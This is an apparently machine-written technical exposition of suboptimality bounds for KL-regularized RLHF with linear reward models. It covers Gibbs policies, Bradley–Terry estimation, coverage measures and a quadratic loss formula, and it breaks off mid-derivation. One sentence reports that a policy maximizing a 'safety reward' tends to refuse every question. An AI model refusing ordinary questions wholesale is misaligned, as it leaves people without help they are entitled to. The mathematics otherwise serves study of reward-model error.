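# Suboptimality bounds for KL-regularized RLHF with linear reward estimates

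## The objective, the reward model and the question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one in each. A second model, fitted to those choices, assigns every possible answer a number, its estimated reward, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high estimated rewards. Because the estimates come from a limited number of noisy comparisons, they differ somewhat from whatever people were judging by, and this error carries over into the trained model.

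Suboptimality is how far the trained model falls short of the best model that perfect knowledge of the reward would have allowed. A suboptimality bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on this shortfall in terms of the number of comparisons and a few other quantities. Theorists best understand the case where the training objective penalizes moving away from the original model and the reward is a linear function of known features of the prompt and the answer.

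### Three stages and a penalty

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, and supervised training on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations produced a starting model. The contractors then ranked outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the starting model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a model through many small adjustments. The last two stages can be repeated with new comparisons of the improved model's outputs, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from the supervised models. The reward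 model therefore learned mainly from answers produced before reinforcement learning, and then had to score the answers of a model that was changing.

The penalty is older than InstructGPT. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. They subtracted a penalty from each answer's reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under the original model. They wrote that this term rewards variety, as an entropy bonus does, and keeps the model in the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the task itself, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language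 Models Part I* (2023) repeats the second reason, that the penalty keeps outputs close to the samples on which the reward model was trained.

### The penalized objective and its maximizer

Write x for a prompt, which comes from some distribution d₀, and a for a response. A policy π is a rule that gives each response a probability π(a|x); a language model is a policy. The reference model π₀ is the model before RLHF. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀ is the average, over responses that π gives, of log π(a|x)/π₀(a|x). It is zero when the two policies agree, grows as π puts weight on responses that π₀ rarely gives, and becomes infinite if π gives a response that π₀ never gives. With r* for the true reward, the penalized objective is

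$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r^*(x,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL weight β is positive, and a small β means a weak penalty. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) took this KL-regularized objective from practice and gave the first theoretical analysis of it in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. The formulation has not changed since, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the same trade-off, with a learned reward as the proxy for a true reward that cannot be observed directly.

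The maximizer has a closed form, and the proof takes a few lines. Fix a prompt and any reward function r, true or estimated, and define

$$\pi_r(a|x)=\frac{\pi_0(a|x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)},\qquad Z_r(x)=\sum_a \pi_0(a|x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,a) = β log(π_r(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + β log Z_r(x). Put this expression for r into the objective and the π₀ terms cancel:

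$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(x,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\beta\log Z_r(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_r, so π_r is the unique maximizer. It is called the Gibbs policy, after the distribution of the same form in statistical physics.

The Gibbs policy favors high-reward responses more strongly as β shrinks. Suppose the reference model gives two responses with equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The Gibbs policy then picks the better response 52.5% of the time at β = 10, 73% at β = 1, and 99.995% at β = 0.1. Every response that the reference model can give keeps some probability, however small β > 0 is. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than e^{1/β} times as likely as it was under the reference model, which is a factor of about 22,000 at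 β = 0.1. Adding a term that depends only on the prompt to the reward doesn't change the policy, because the extra factor cancels against Z_r. This is convenient because comparisons between two responses to the same prompt cannot reveal such a term.

### Preferences, features and the fit

To get from comparisons to rewards one needs a model of how people choose. Nearly all the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

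$$P(a^1\succ a^2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,a^1)-r^*(x,a^2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people are equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal rewards, and they prefer the better response 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1. Human comparisons are indeed noisy. When Ziegler and his co-authors labelled four-way comparisons for sentiment and summarization themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. But the noise may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which excludes, for instance, cycles in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

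The preference model also fixes the unit of reward. A reward difference is the logarithm of the odds of preference, so doubling all rewards means that people choose the higher-reward answer more consistently. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that one could divide all rewards by a temperature parameter, which they set to 1. β multiplies the KL divergence in the penalty, so it is in the same unit as reward. Ziegler et al. rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's answers, so a β from their experiments is not directly comparable with the same number in a theorem.

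The linear reward class consists of the functions

$$r_\theta(x,a)=\langle\theta,\phi(x,a)\rangle,\qquad \|\phi(x,a)\|\le 1,\quad \|\theta\|\le B.$$

Here φ is a known function that maps a prompt and response to d numbers, called features, and θ is an unknown list of d weights. The true reward belongs to the class, with some parameter θ*. The bounds on φ and θ keep every reward between −B and B.

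This assumption partly matches practice. The reward model in *Secrets of RLHF* is a pre-trained transformer whose last layer is replaced by a linear layer that computes one score from the final token. Ziegler and colleagues likewise initialized theirs as a random linear function of the language model's final embedding. Their GPT-2 had embeddings of size 1,280, so d would be 1,280. The assumption departs from practice by holding φ fixed. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the InstructGPT researchers could keep training the features when they fitted the reward, and the theory simplifies this by training only the last layer.

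The usual fit is maximum likelihood: choose the θ that makes the observed choices most probable. For n comparisons, with yᵢ = 1 if the labeller preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, and with the feature difference zᵢ = φ(xᵢ,aᵢ¹) − φ(xᵢ,aᵢ²), the estimate θ̂ maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log\sigma(\langle\theta,z_i\rangle)+(1-y_i)\log\sigma(-\langle\theta,z_i\rangle)\Big]\quad\text{over }\|\theta\|\le B.$$

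This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The sum is concave in θ, so a computer can find the maximum reliably. The features enter the sum only through the differences zᵢ, so if none of these has a component in some direction, the data carry no information about θ in that direction. Coverage, meaning how well the sampled responses represent those on which the reward must be accurate, determines the size of most of the bounds.

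### Loss, sample complexity and the size of a class

Let r̂ be the estimated reward, π* the Gibbs policy of r* and π̂ the Gibbs policy of r̂. The penalized loss is J(π*) − J(π̂), which is never negative because π* maximizes J. The policy π* does not earn the highest possible reward, because J also penalizes divergence from the reference model. A small penalized loss therefore means that π̂ is nearly as good as the best policy at that β. Zhu and colleagues instead measured the shortfall in true reward against a policy that always gives the highest-reward response, with no KL term on either side, so bounds on the two quantities are not interchangeable.

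The sample complexity of a method is the number of comparisons it needs for its loss to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random data. A loss that shrinks like 1/√n gives a sample complexity of order 1/ε², and a loss that shrinks like 1/n gives one of order 1/ε. Cutting the loss tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many comparisons at the first rate and ten times as many at the second.

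Sample complexity also grows with the variety of rewards that the fit must tell apart. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, measure this variety for general reward classes by the covering number N(ε), which is the smallest number of functions such that every reward in the class lies within ε of one of them at every prompt and response. The logarithm of N(ε) is what enters the bounds. For the linear class it is easy to estimate. Two parameters at distance ε give rewards that differ by at most ε, since the features have length at most 1, so it suffices to cover a ball of radius B in d dimensions with balls of radius ε. That takes at most (1 + 2B/ε)^d of them, and hence

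$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le d\,\log(1+2B/\varepsilon).$$

With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 1,280, this is about 6,800. Making ε ten times smaller raises it by less than half, while doubling d doubles it. So when results for general classes are applied to linear rewards, log N(ε) becomes roughly d.

### The exact optimizer

Almost all of this work assumes that the researcher can compute a given reward function's Gibbs policy exactly. Xiong and colleagues call this ability a policy improvement oracle, and Zhao and colleagues adopt the same assumption. It separates errors in the reward from errors in the optimization and sets the optimization errors to zero.

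The formula is infeasible to evaluate in practice because the normalizer Z_r(x) is a sum over all responses. For the 24-token continuations in Ziegler's style tasks, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the sum has more than 10¹¹² terms. One can instead draw responses from the reference model and keep each with probability exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between its reward and the best one. However, Xiong and colleagues calculate that with a typical gap of 1 and β = 0.1, only about 0.00004 of the draws survive. They propose lowering the penalty in stages and sampling each intermediate Gibbs policy from the one before. In the same example, using eleven stages keeps the survival rate above 0.36 at every stage.

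PPO, the usual tool, only approximates the maximizer. Xiong and colleagues describe it as much less stable than supervised training and sensitive to implementation details. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference model. The Gibbs policy for a given reward and β is unique, so at least some of those runs cannot have reached it. For some experiments, the researchers adjusted β during training to hit a target divergence instead of keeping it constant.

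Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) combines the two steps. By the rearrangement above, a reward difference equals β times a difference of log-ratios between the policy and the reference model, because the normalizer depends only on the prompt and cancels. DPO therefore writes the Bradley–Terry likelihood in terms of the language model and fits the model directly to the comparisons. This removes the need for an oracle but requires another idealization, an exact fit of a large neural network. A theorem about π̂ applies to a model trained with PPO or DPO to the extent that the model is close to π̂.

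### From practice to theory, and two meanings of η

Theory lagged practice by about four years. At the start of 2023, Zhu and colleagues analysed linear rewards under the Bradley–Terry model, but without the KL penalty. They found that on some problems the policy that greedily follows the maximum-likelihood reward does badly no matter how many comparisons there are. Later that year, Xiong and colleagues objected to modelling RLHF with the greedy policy, because it is deterministic and a language model should produce varied text. They also noted that the maximizer of a "safety reward" tends to refuse every question. They therefore recast the problem as a KL-regularized contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward, and the action does not affect the next situation. In RLHF, the situation is a prompt and the action is an entire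 response.

The letter η stands for the KL weight in some later papers and for its inverse in others, so a large η can mean a strong penalty or a weak one.

| Work | KL weight as written there | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | β | none |
| *Secrets of RLHF* | η | η = β |
| Xiong and colleagues | η | η = β |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1/η | η = 1/β |

The expression η/ε in Zhao and colleagues becomes 1/(βε) here, and their condition η > 4 becomes β < 1/4. Xiong and colleagues also use β, but for the width of a confidence interval. In every formula below, β is only the KL weight.

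### The question

Let Δ(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − r*(x,a) be the reward error. The question is how much worse this error makes the policy, and the average size of Δ is not enough to answer it. Suppose that, for some prompt, the reference model gives one particular bad response once in a thousand tries. That response has true reward 0 and all others have 0.5. The reward model scores the others correctly but scores the bad one at 1. The mean squared error on the reference model's own answers is only 0.001. Yet at β = 0.1 the trained policy gives the bad response 13% of the time, for a penalized loss of 0.12, and at β = 0.05 it does so 96% of the time, for a loss of 0.80.

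If the error has the opposite sign, so that the rare response is worth 0.5 like the rest but the reward model scores it at −0.5, the loss at β = 0.1 is about 0.0001. The error is as large and as rare as before, but the policy merely stops giving a response that it hardly ever gave. The policy shifts probability toward responses whose reward is overestimated and away from underestimated ones, so which errors matter depends partly on the policy. Ziegler and colleagues raised this concern in 2019, warning that a reward model trained on the reference model's samples faces a large distribution shift once the policy has moved, and they collected new comparisons during training to counter it. A bound on the loss has to specify the responses on which Δ must be small, and how the loss depends on β and on the size of Δ on those responses.

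## Estimating a linear reward from comparisons, and what coverage means

The comparisons leave θ undetermined along any direction orthogonal to every feature difference zᵢ. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). The difference is always ±(0,1), so no number of comparisons determines the weight on the first feature. But that weight shifts both rewards by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the Gibbs policy.

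As *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states, a Bradley–Terry fit can at best give a reward r̂ for which the average of (r̂ − r* − c(x))² over the reference model's responses is small, for some function c of the prompt alone. From here on, "accurate" means accurate up to such a shift c(x).

Other ambiguities in the reward are harmful. Suppose each response has its own feature, so that its reward is unrelated to any other response's, and a graph links every two responses that a labeller has compared. As Zhu and colleagues note, the comparisons can determine all rewards up to a common constant if the graph is connected. If labellers compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, adding the same number to the rewards of A and B leaves the likelihood unchanged but can change the policy a great deal.

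### How accurate the fit is

To measure what the data determine in each direction of feature space, collect the feature differences in one matrix:

$$\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top .$$

The small constant λ > 0 makes Σ invertible even if the data miss some direction entirely. For a vector v, write ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv). Apart from the λ term, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ is the sum of squared errors in the reward differences of the n training pairs, so Xiong and colleagues call it the in-sample error. Both they and Zhu and colleagues use the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for an absolute constant C:

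$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2}+\lambda B^2}.$$

With λ of order d/(γ²B²) or less, the right side is of order √(d + log(1/δ))/γ. It doesn't shrink with n, because Σ grows with n. Zhu and colleagues divide Σ by n, which puts a factor of 1/√n on the right side.

A short calculation shows where d and γ come from. Take λ = 0, assume Σ is invertible, and let L be the log-likelihood, e = θ̂ − θ* the error and g the gradient of L at θ*. The curvature of L in any direction is at least γ times that of Σ, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed reward differences. Since θ̂ maximizes L,

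$$0\le L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta^*)\le\langle g,e\rangle-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|e\|_\Sigma^2 .$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ⟨g,e⟩ ≤ ‖g‖_{Σ⁻¹}‖e‖_Σ, so ‖e‖_Σ ≤ (2/γ)‖g‖_{Σ⁻¹}. The gradient g is pure label noise, the sum of the zᵢ weighted by the gap between each label and its probability. Each label has variance at most 1/4, so the expected value of ‖g‖²_{Σ⁻¹} is at most d/4. The average in-sample error is therefore at most √d/γ, and the log(1/δ) term accounts for unlucky draws. The calculation assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on earlier labels. When it does, as in online collection, Xiong and colleagues use a slightly larger bound with d log(T/δ) in place of d + log(1/δ), where T is the number of rounds.

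### The slope constant

The slope of the logistic function at a reward difference u is 1/(2 + eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ). It is greatest at u = 0, where it equals 1/4, and it falls off exponentially on both sides. Over differences of at most B the smallest slope is

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}} .$$

γ is 0.197 for B = 1 and 0.0066 for B = 5. It shrinks because lopsided comparisons carry little information. Labellers prefer the better response 99.3% of the time when the rewards differ by 5 and 99.8% of the time when they differ by 6, and telling those two rates apart takes many labels. The number of comparisons the bound requires for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/γ², so going from B = 1 to B = 5 multiplies it by about 870.

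The papers are inconsistent about whether the formula for the smallest slope uses B or 2B. If features have length at most 1 and θ has length at most B, two rewards can differ by as much as 2B, so the smallest slope is 1/(2 + e^{2B} + e^{−2B}), or 0.000045 at B = 5. Xiong and colleagues use B in their formula for this slope, γ, which is correct if all rewards lie in a range of length B. Zhu and colleagues use B for their pairwise bound and 2B for a later theorem on rankings.

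In either version, γ describes the least informative pair that the assumptions allow. Comparisons between responses of similar quality have slopes near 1/4, so a dataset of mostly such comparisons will give a much better fit than the bound guarantees. The exponent may also be pessimistic, since 1/γ² is about e^{2B} for large B, while the sample sizes that Zhao and colleagues derive for general reward classes contain only e^B. They attribute the e^B factor to the non-linearity of the preference model and note that it is common in this literature.

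### From the parameter to a new response

Policies depend on rewards, so the next step is to turn an error in θ into an error in the reward difference of a new pair. If z is the pair's feature difference, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

$$|\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,z\rangle|\le\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma .$$

The first factor, ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹}, is the uncertainty of the pair, and the second is the in-sample error. The uncertainty depends only on which pairs the labellers saw, not on how they voted, so one can compute it before collecting any labels. If k of the comparisons point exactly along a unit vector z and the others are orthogonal to it, the uncertainty of z is 1/√(k + λ). The inequality is sharp only when the error points in the worst direction for z. The root-mean-square error over the training pairs is at most √d/(γ√n), but applying the inequality to each pair separately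 gives a bound of about d/(γ√n), which is √d times larger.

Uncertainty can't stay high for long on pairs that labellers keep seeing. Let z₁, z₂, … be any sequence of vectors of length at most 1, let Z_t = λI + Σ_{s<t} z_s z_sᵀ, and let u_t = ‖z_t‖_{Z_t⁻¹} be the uncertainty of z_t just before it joins the data. Adding z_t multiplies the determinant of Z_t by exactly 1 + u_t². After T steps the trace is at most dλ + T, which keeps the determinant below (λ + T/d)^d. Taking logarithms and using min{1, x} ≤ 2 log(1 + x),

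$$\sum_{t=1}^T\min\{1,u_t^2\}\le 2d\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

This is the elliptical potential lemma. The left side grows only logarithmically in T, rather than linearly, so the average squared uncertainty of the next pair falls roughly like d/T. Xiong and colleagues quote a version that bounds how many times the uncertainty can exceed a given threshold, however long the sequence. With λ = 1, it exceeds 1 at most 3.9d times. For d = 1,280, that is about 4,950 times, and the uncertainty exceeds 0.1 at most about 1.8 million times.

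The lemma applies only to the pairs in the sequence. If the reference model supplies all the pairs and the trained policy favors responses of a different kind, their rewards may be as uncertain as they were before labelling began. Coverage conditions limit this uncertainty.

### Measures of coverage

One way to measure coverage is to compare probabilities. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, define for a set of policies Π

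$$C^{\Pi}=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi,\,x,\,a}\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)},\qquad C^{\pi^*}=\sup_{x,\,a}\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)} .$$

C^Π measures all-policy coverage and C^{π*} measures single-policy coverage. A small value means good coverage. The ratio is useful because the mean squared reward error over responses from a policy π is at most the largest ratio of π to π₀ times the mean squared error over responses from π₀.

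If Π contains every policy, C^Π is too large to be useful for language models. A policy that always gives one particular response has ratio 1/π₀(a|x), so C^Π is at least the number of possible responses, which is more than 10¹¹² for the 24-token continuations in Ziegler's experiments. Gibbs policies have much smaller ratios, at most e^{2B/β} when rewards lie between −B and B. For B = 1 and β = 0.1 this limit is about 5 × 10⁸, which is still a very large factor to have in a bound.

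Single-policy coverage can be excellent even when the trained policy is bad. In the earlier example of a rare bad response with an overestimated reward, π* hardly ever gives that response and C^{π*} is 1.001, but at β = 0.1 the trained policy gives it about 130 times as often as the reference model does. Many guarantees under single-policy coverage therefore rely on pessimism, which means lowering the estimated reward where data are scarce.

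Song and colleagues' KL-ball coverage lies between the two. They take all policies whose average KL divergence from the reference model is at most some radius, and define C_KL as the largest probability ratio any of them reaches. The trained policy π̂ does at least as well as π₀ on the estimated reward minus the penalty, and π₀ has zero penalty, so β times the KL divergence of π̂ is at most its gain in estimated reward over π₀. If the estimated reward always lies between −R and R, the divergence is at most 2R/β, which gives the radius. When r̂ is bounded this way, they bound the penalized loss by a constant times C_KL times the root-mean-square reward error on the reference model's responses. The bound on r̂ is essential, and they point out that clipping or normalizing rewards enforces it in practice, whereas the reward implicit in DPO is unbounded.

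C_KL is always finite, but Song and colleagues warn that it can be exponentially large, and they have to assume that it isn't. This assumption is demanding for long responses. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the radius is 20, and a policy within it can give a response of reference probability 10⁻¹¹² more than 7% of the time. The ratio of the policy's probability to the reference probability then exceeds 10¹¹⁰, which is barely better than the figure for all policies. The condition is far milder when applied only to Gibbs policies, because e^{2B/β} bounds the ratio.

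With linear rewards, coverage conditions based on probability ratios can be much too strict because they ignore the features. Song and colleagues consider three responses with features (1,0), (½,½) and (0,1). The first two differ by (½,−½), and the first and third differ by twice that. Comparisons between the first two responses therefore determine the third's reward relative to the first, even if nobody has sampled the third and its probability ratio is infinite.

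Feature-based coverage takes this into account. Let φ̄(x) be the average feature vector of the reference model's responses to x, and let Σ₀ be the covariance of φ(x,a) around φ̄(x), averaged over prompts. Define

$$D^2(x,a)=\|\phi(x,a)-\bar\phi(x)\|^2_{\Sigma_0^{-1}},\qquad D^2=\sup_{x,a}D^2(x,a),\qquad D^2_{\pi^*}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0,\,a\sim\pi^*}\,D^2(x,a).$$

D² is the all-policy coverage measure and D²_{π*} is the single-policy one. Zhao and colleagues define D² for any reward class. Their definition compares two reward functions by taking their difference and subtracting a shift that depends only on the prompt. D² is the smallest number such that the square of this shifted difference, at any response, is at most D² times the average within-prompt variance of the difference under the reference model. For linear rewards, centring the features at φ̄(x) gives the shift. If both responses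 in every comparison come from the reference model, each comparison adds 2Σ₀ to Σ on average, so for large n the squared uncertainty of a response relative to φ̄(x) is about D²(x,a)/(2n).

The average of D²(x,a) over the reference model's responses is exactly d, so D² can't be smaller than d. Zhao and colleagues note that sampling from a G-optimal design brings D² down to order d, but there is no particular reason for a supervised language model to be such a design. D² also depends on how often each prompt appears. If each prompt-response pair has its own feature and the learner observes rewards directly, D²(x,a) is 1/(d₀(x)π₀(a|x)), so a prompt that appears once in a million makes D² at least a million, however the model responds to it.

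A small value of one kind of measure does not guarantee a small value of the other. Zhao and colleagues state this for D² and KL-ball coverage, and Zhao, Ji and colleagues state it for C^{π*} and D²_{π*}. The three responses above show one direction. An example of the other is a set of a thousand unrelated responses, all equally likely and equally good. Then π* is the reference model and C^{π*} = 1, but D²_{π*} = 999, because the data must still determine 999 separate reward differences.

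Xiong and colleagues use a weaker single-policy condition, which requires the data to cover only one direction, the difference v between the average features of π* and those of a fixed comparison policy. If Σ exceeds cn·vvᵀ for some constant c > 0, the uncertainty of v is at most 1/√(cn), however poorly the data cover other directions.

### One feature covered a hundred times better than another

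Suppose a response has two features, length and citation. Length is ½ for a long response and −½ for a short one, and the reference model produces both equally often. Citation is ½ if the response cites a source and −½ if it doesn't, and the reference model cites a source in one of every 400 responses, independently of length. The variance of length is 0.25 and that of citation is about 0.0025. Of 20,000 comparisons, about 10,000 pair a long response with a short one, and only about 100 pair a response that cites a source with one that doesn't. Ignoring λ, Σ is close to a diagonal matrix with entries 10,000 and 100, so the uncertainties are about 0.01 for length and 0.1 for citation.

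If reward differences are at most 1, then γ = 0.197 and neither weight is larger than 1 in size. The in-sample error is at most √2/0.197 = 7.2 on average, so the error is at most 0.07 in the length weight and 0.72 in the citation weight. The bound on the citation weight is nearly worthless, since guessing zero without any data would be off by at most 1. The actual errors are smaller. If both true weights are near zero, every slope is about 1/4, and the standard errors are 0.02 for length and 0.2 for citations. But an error of 0.2 is still serious at β = 0.1. Overestimating the citation weight by that much multiplies the odds of a citation by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises the share of responses with citations from 0.25% to 1.8%.

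The coverage measures differ widely on this reference model. The table uses β = 0.1 and a true reward with weight 0.5 on one feature and 0 on the other.

| Measure | Only length matters | Only citation matters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio, all policies | 800 | 800 |
| KL ball of radius 10 | 800 | 800 |
| D², all responses | 400 | 400 |
| Probability ratio, π* only | 2 | 108 |
| D² averaged over π* | 2 | 109 |

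Restricting the comparison to the KL ball doesn't help here, because the ball contains every policy. Its radius is 10 for rewards between −½ and ½, while the largest possible divergence, that of a policy that always gives one of the rarest responses, is log 800 ≈ 6.7. The single-policy measures depend entirely on what people want. If they care about length, the reference model already samples the relevant responses as well as any model could, but if they care about citations, π* cites a source 27% of the time and those responses account for most of its coverage problem.

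Drawing more pairs from the same model would eventually give an accurate estimate of the citation weight, but reducing its uncertainty to 0.01 takes 2 million pairs. A sampler that cites a source in half of its responses needs only 20,000, and its D² is 2, the smallest possible value with two features.

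## Why the reward error enters squared

Coverage limits how large the reward error Δ can be on a given set of responses, and the shape of J near its maximum at π* determines how much loss that error causes. A smooth function is flat at its maximum, so a small move away from π* lowers J by an amount proportional to the square of the move. A reward error of size Δ changes the policy's log-probabilities by about Δ/β. The KL penalty makes the resulting loss roughly β times the square of that change, which is of order Δ²/β.

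### The penalized loss is a KL divergence

The rearrangement that identified the Gibbs policy as the maximizer holds for every policy, good or bad. With r* as the reward and an average over prompts, it reads

$$J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\log Z_{r^*}(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

At π = π* the divergence is zero, so the first term on the right equals J(π*). Hence, for any policy π,

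$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The reference model affects the loss only through π*. Zhao and colleagues use this identity to prove lower bounds because it holds for any policy an algorithm might return. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves it for sequential decision-making and credits papers from 2017 and 2020. Liu notes that finding a policy with loss at most ε is equivalent to learning π* to a KL accuracy of ε/β. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a divergence of 0.1.

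The order of the two policies in the divergence matters because the average is over responses that π gives. If π gives a response with probability q and π* gives it with a far smaller probability p, that response contributes about βq log(q/p), which can be large. If π instead never gives a response that π* gives with probability p, and otherwise keeps the proportions of π*, the loss is only β log(1/(1−p)), or about βp. This is why, in the earlier example of a rare response at β = 0.1, overestimating the response's reward gave a loss of 0.12, while underestimating it gave a loss of only 0.0001, which is βp for p = 0.001.

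### The variance formula

Now let π be π̂, the Gibbs policy of the estimated reward r* + Δ. Since π* already contains the factor e^{r*/β}, π̂ is proportional to π* times e^{Δ/β}. Fix a prompt and connect the two policies by a path: for t between 0 and 1, let π_t be the Gibbs policy of r* + tΔ, so that π_0 on this path is π* (not the reference model) and π_1 is π̂. Define

$$A(t)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi^*(a|x)\,e^{t\Delta(x,a)/\beta}.$$

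Differentiating once gives the average error under π_t, and differentiating again gives its variance divided by β:

$$A'(t)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}[\Delta(x,a)],\qquad A''(t)=\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_t}(\Delta(x,a)).$$

The logarithm of π_t/π* is (tΔ − A(t))/β, so β KL(π_t‖π*) = tA′(t) − A(t). This quantity is zero at t = 0, and its derivative is tA″(t), because the two A′ terms cancel. Integrating from 0 to 1 and averaging over prompts,

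$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_t}\big(\Delta(x,a)\big)\,dt .$$

This formula involves no approximation. If the variance hardly changes along the path, the integral of t contributes a factor of ½, and

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi^*}\big(\Delta(x,a)\big).$$

Adding a constant to every value does not change the variance. Any part of the error that depends only on the prompt therefore does not affect the formula, and this is exactly the part that cannot be estimated from comparisons.

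Suppose a prompt has two responses that the reference model gives equally often, with true rewards 1 and 0, and β = 0.5. Then π* picks the first response 88.1% of the time. If the reward model overestimates the first reward by 0.2, π̂ picks it 91.7% of the time, and the exact loss is 0.0034. Halving the overestimate to 0.1 makes the loss about 3.6 times smaller, at 0.00095, which is close to the factor of 4 that an exactly quadratic loss would give. The overestimate raises the average true reward, but the extra KL penalty outweighs the gain. An underestimate of 0.2 gives a larger loss, 0.0051, because it moves the policy towards an even split, where the variance is larger.

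For small errors, the effect of β depends on how close the true rewards are. In the same example, an error of δ in one of the two rewards causes a loss of about 0.098δ² at β = 1, 0.105δ² at β = 0.5 and 0.035δ² at β = 0.25. Lowering β increases the factor 1/(2β), but it also concentrates π* on the better response, which eventually outweighs the increase. At β = 0.1 the coefficient is only 0.0002. If the two true rewards were equal, π* would stay at an even split and the coefficient would be 1/(8β), which keeps growing as β falls. Liu observed the effect of concentration in simulations of a two-choice problem, where the measured loss decayed exponentially as π* favored one choice more strongly.

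### A missing factor in a published lemma

Zhao and colleagues differentiate along the same path and apply the mean value theorem instead of integrating. Applied to tA′(t) − A(t), averaged over prompts, the theorem gives a point s between 0 and 1 at which

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\frac{s}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_s}\big(\Delta(x,a)\big)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_s}\big[\Delta(x,a)^2\big].$$

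Their appendix keeps the factor s, which they write as γ, but Lemma 3.9 in the February 2025 revision of their preprint states the equality without it. For small errors, omitting s overstates the loss by a factor of about two. In the two-response example with an overestimate of 0.2, the variance divided by β falls from 0.0084 at π* to 0.0061 at π̂, so no point on the path gives the true loss of 0.0034. The omission does not affect their theorems, which use only the upper bound. That bound is correct because s is at most 1.

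The last step in their lemma replaces the variance of the error with its mean square. This makes the bound loose when the error contains a large shift common to all responses. If the reward model overestimated both responses by 1, the policy would be unchanged and the loss would be zero, but the mean-square bound would be 1/β = 2. Subtracting a suitable function of the prompt from r̂ before applying the bound fixes this without changing π̂.

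### Where the older analysis lost the square

Before this result, most analyses of the penalized objective gave a loss proportional to Δ, and Zhao and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues as an example. Let Ĵ be the penalized objective with r̂ in place of r*. For any policy, J is Ĵ minus the average of Δ, so

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta]-\big(\hat J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big).$$

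Here the averages run over prompts as well as responses. The final bracket is never negative, because π̂ maximizes Ĵ, so the older argument drops it. It then bounds each of the two remaining averages by the average size of the error. If C is the largest ratio of any policy's probabilities to the reference model's, this gives

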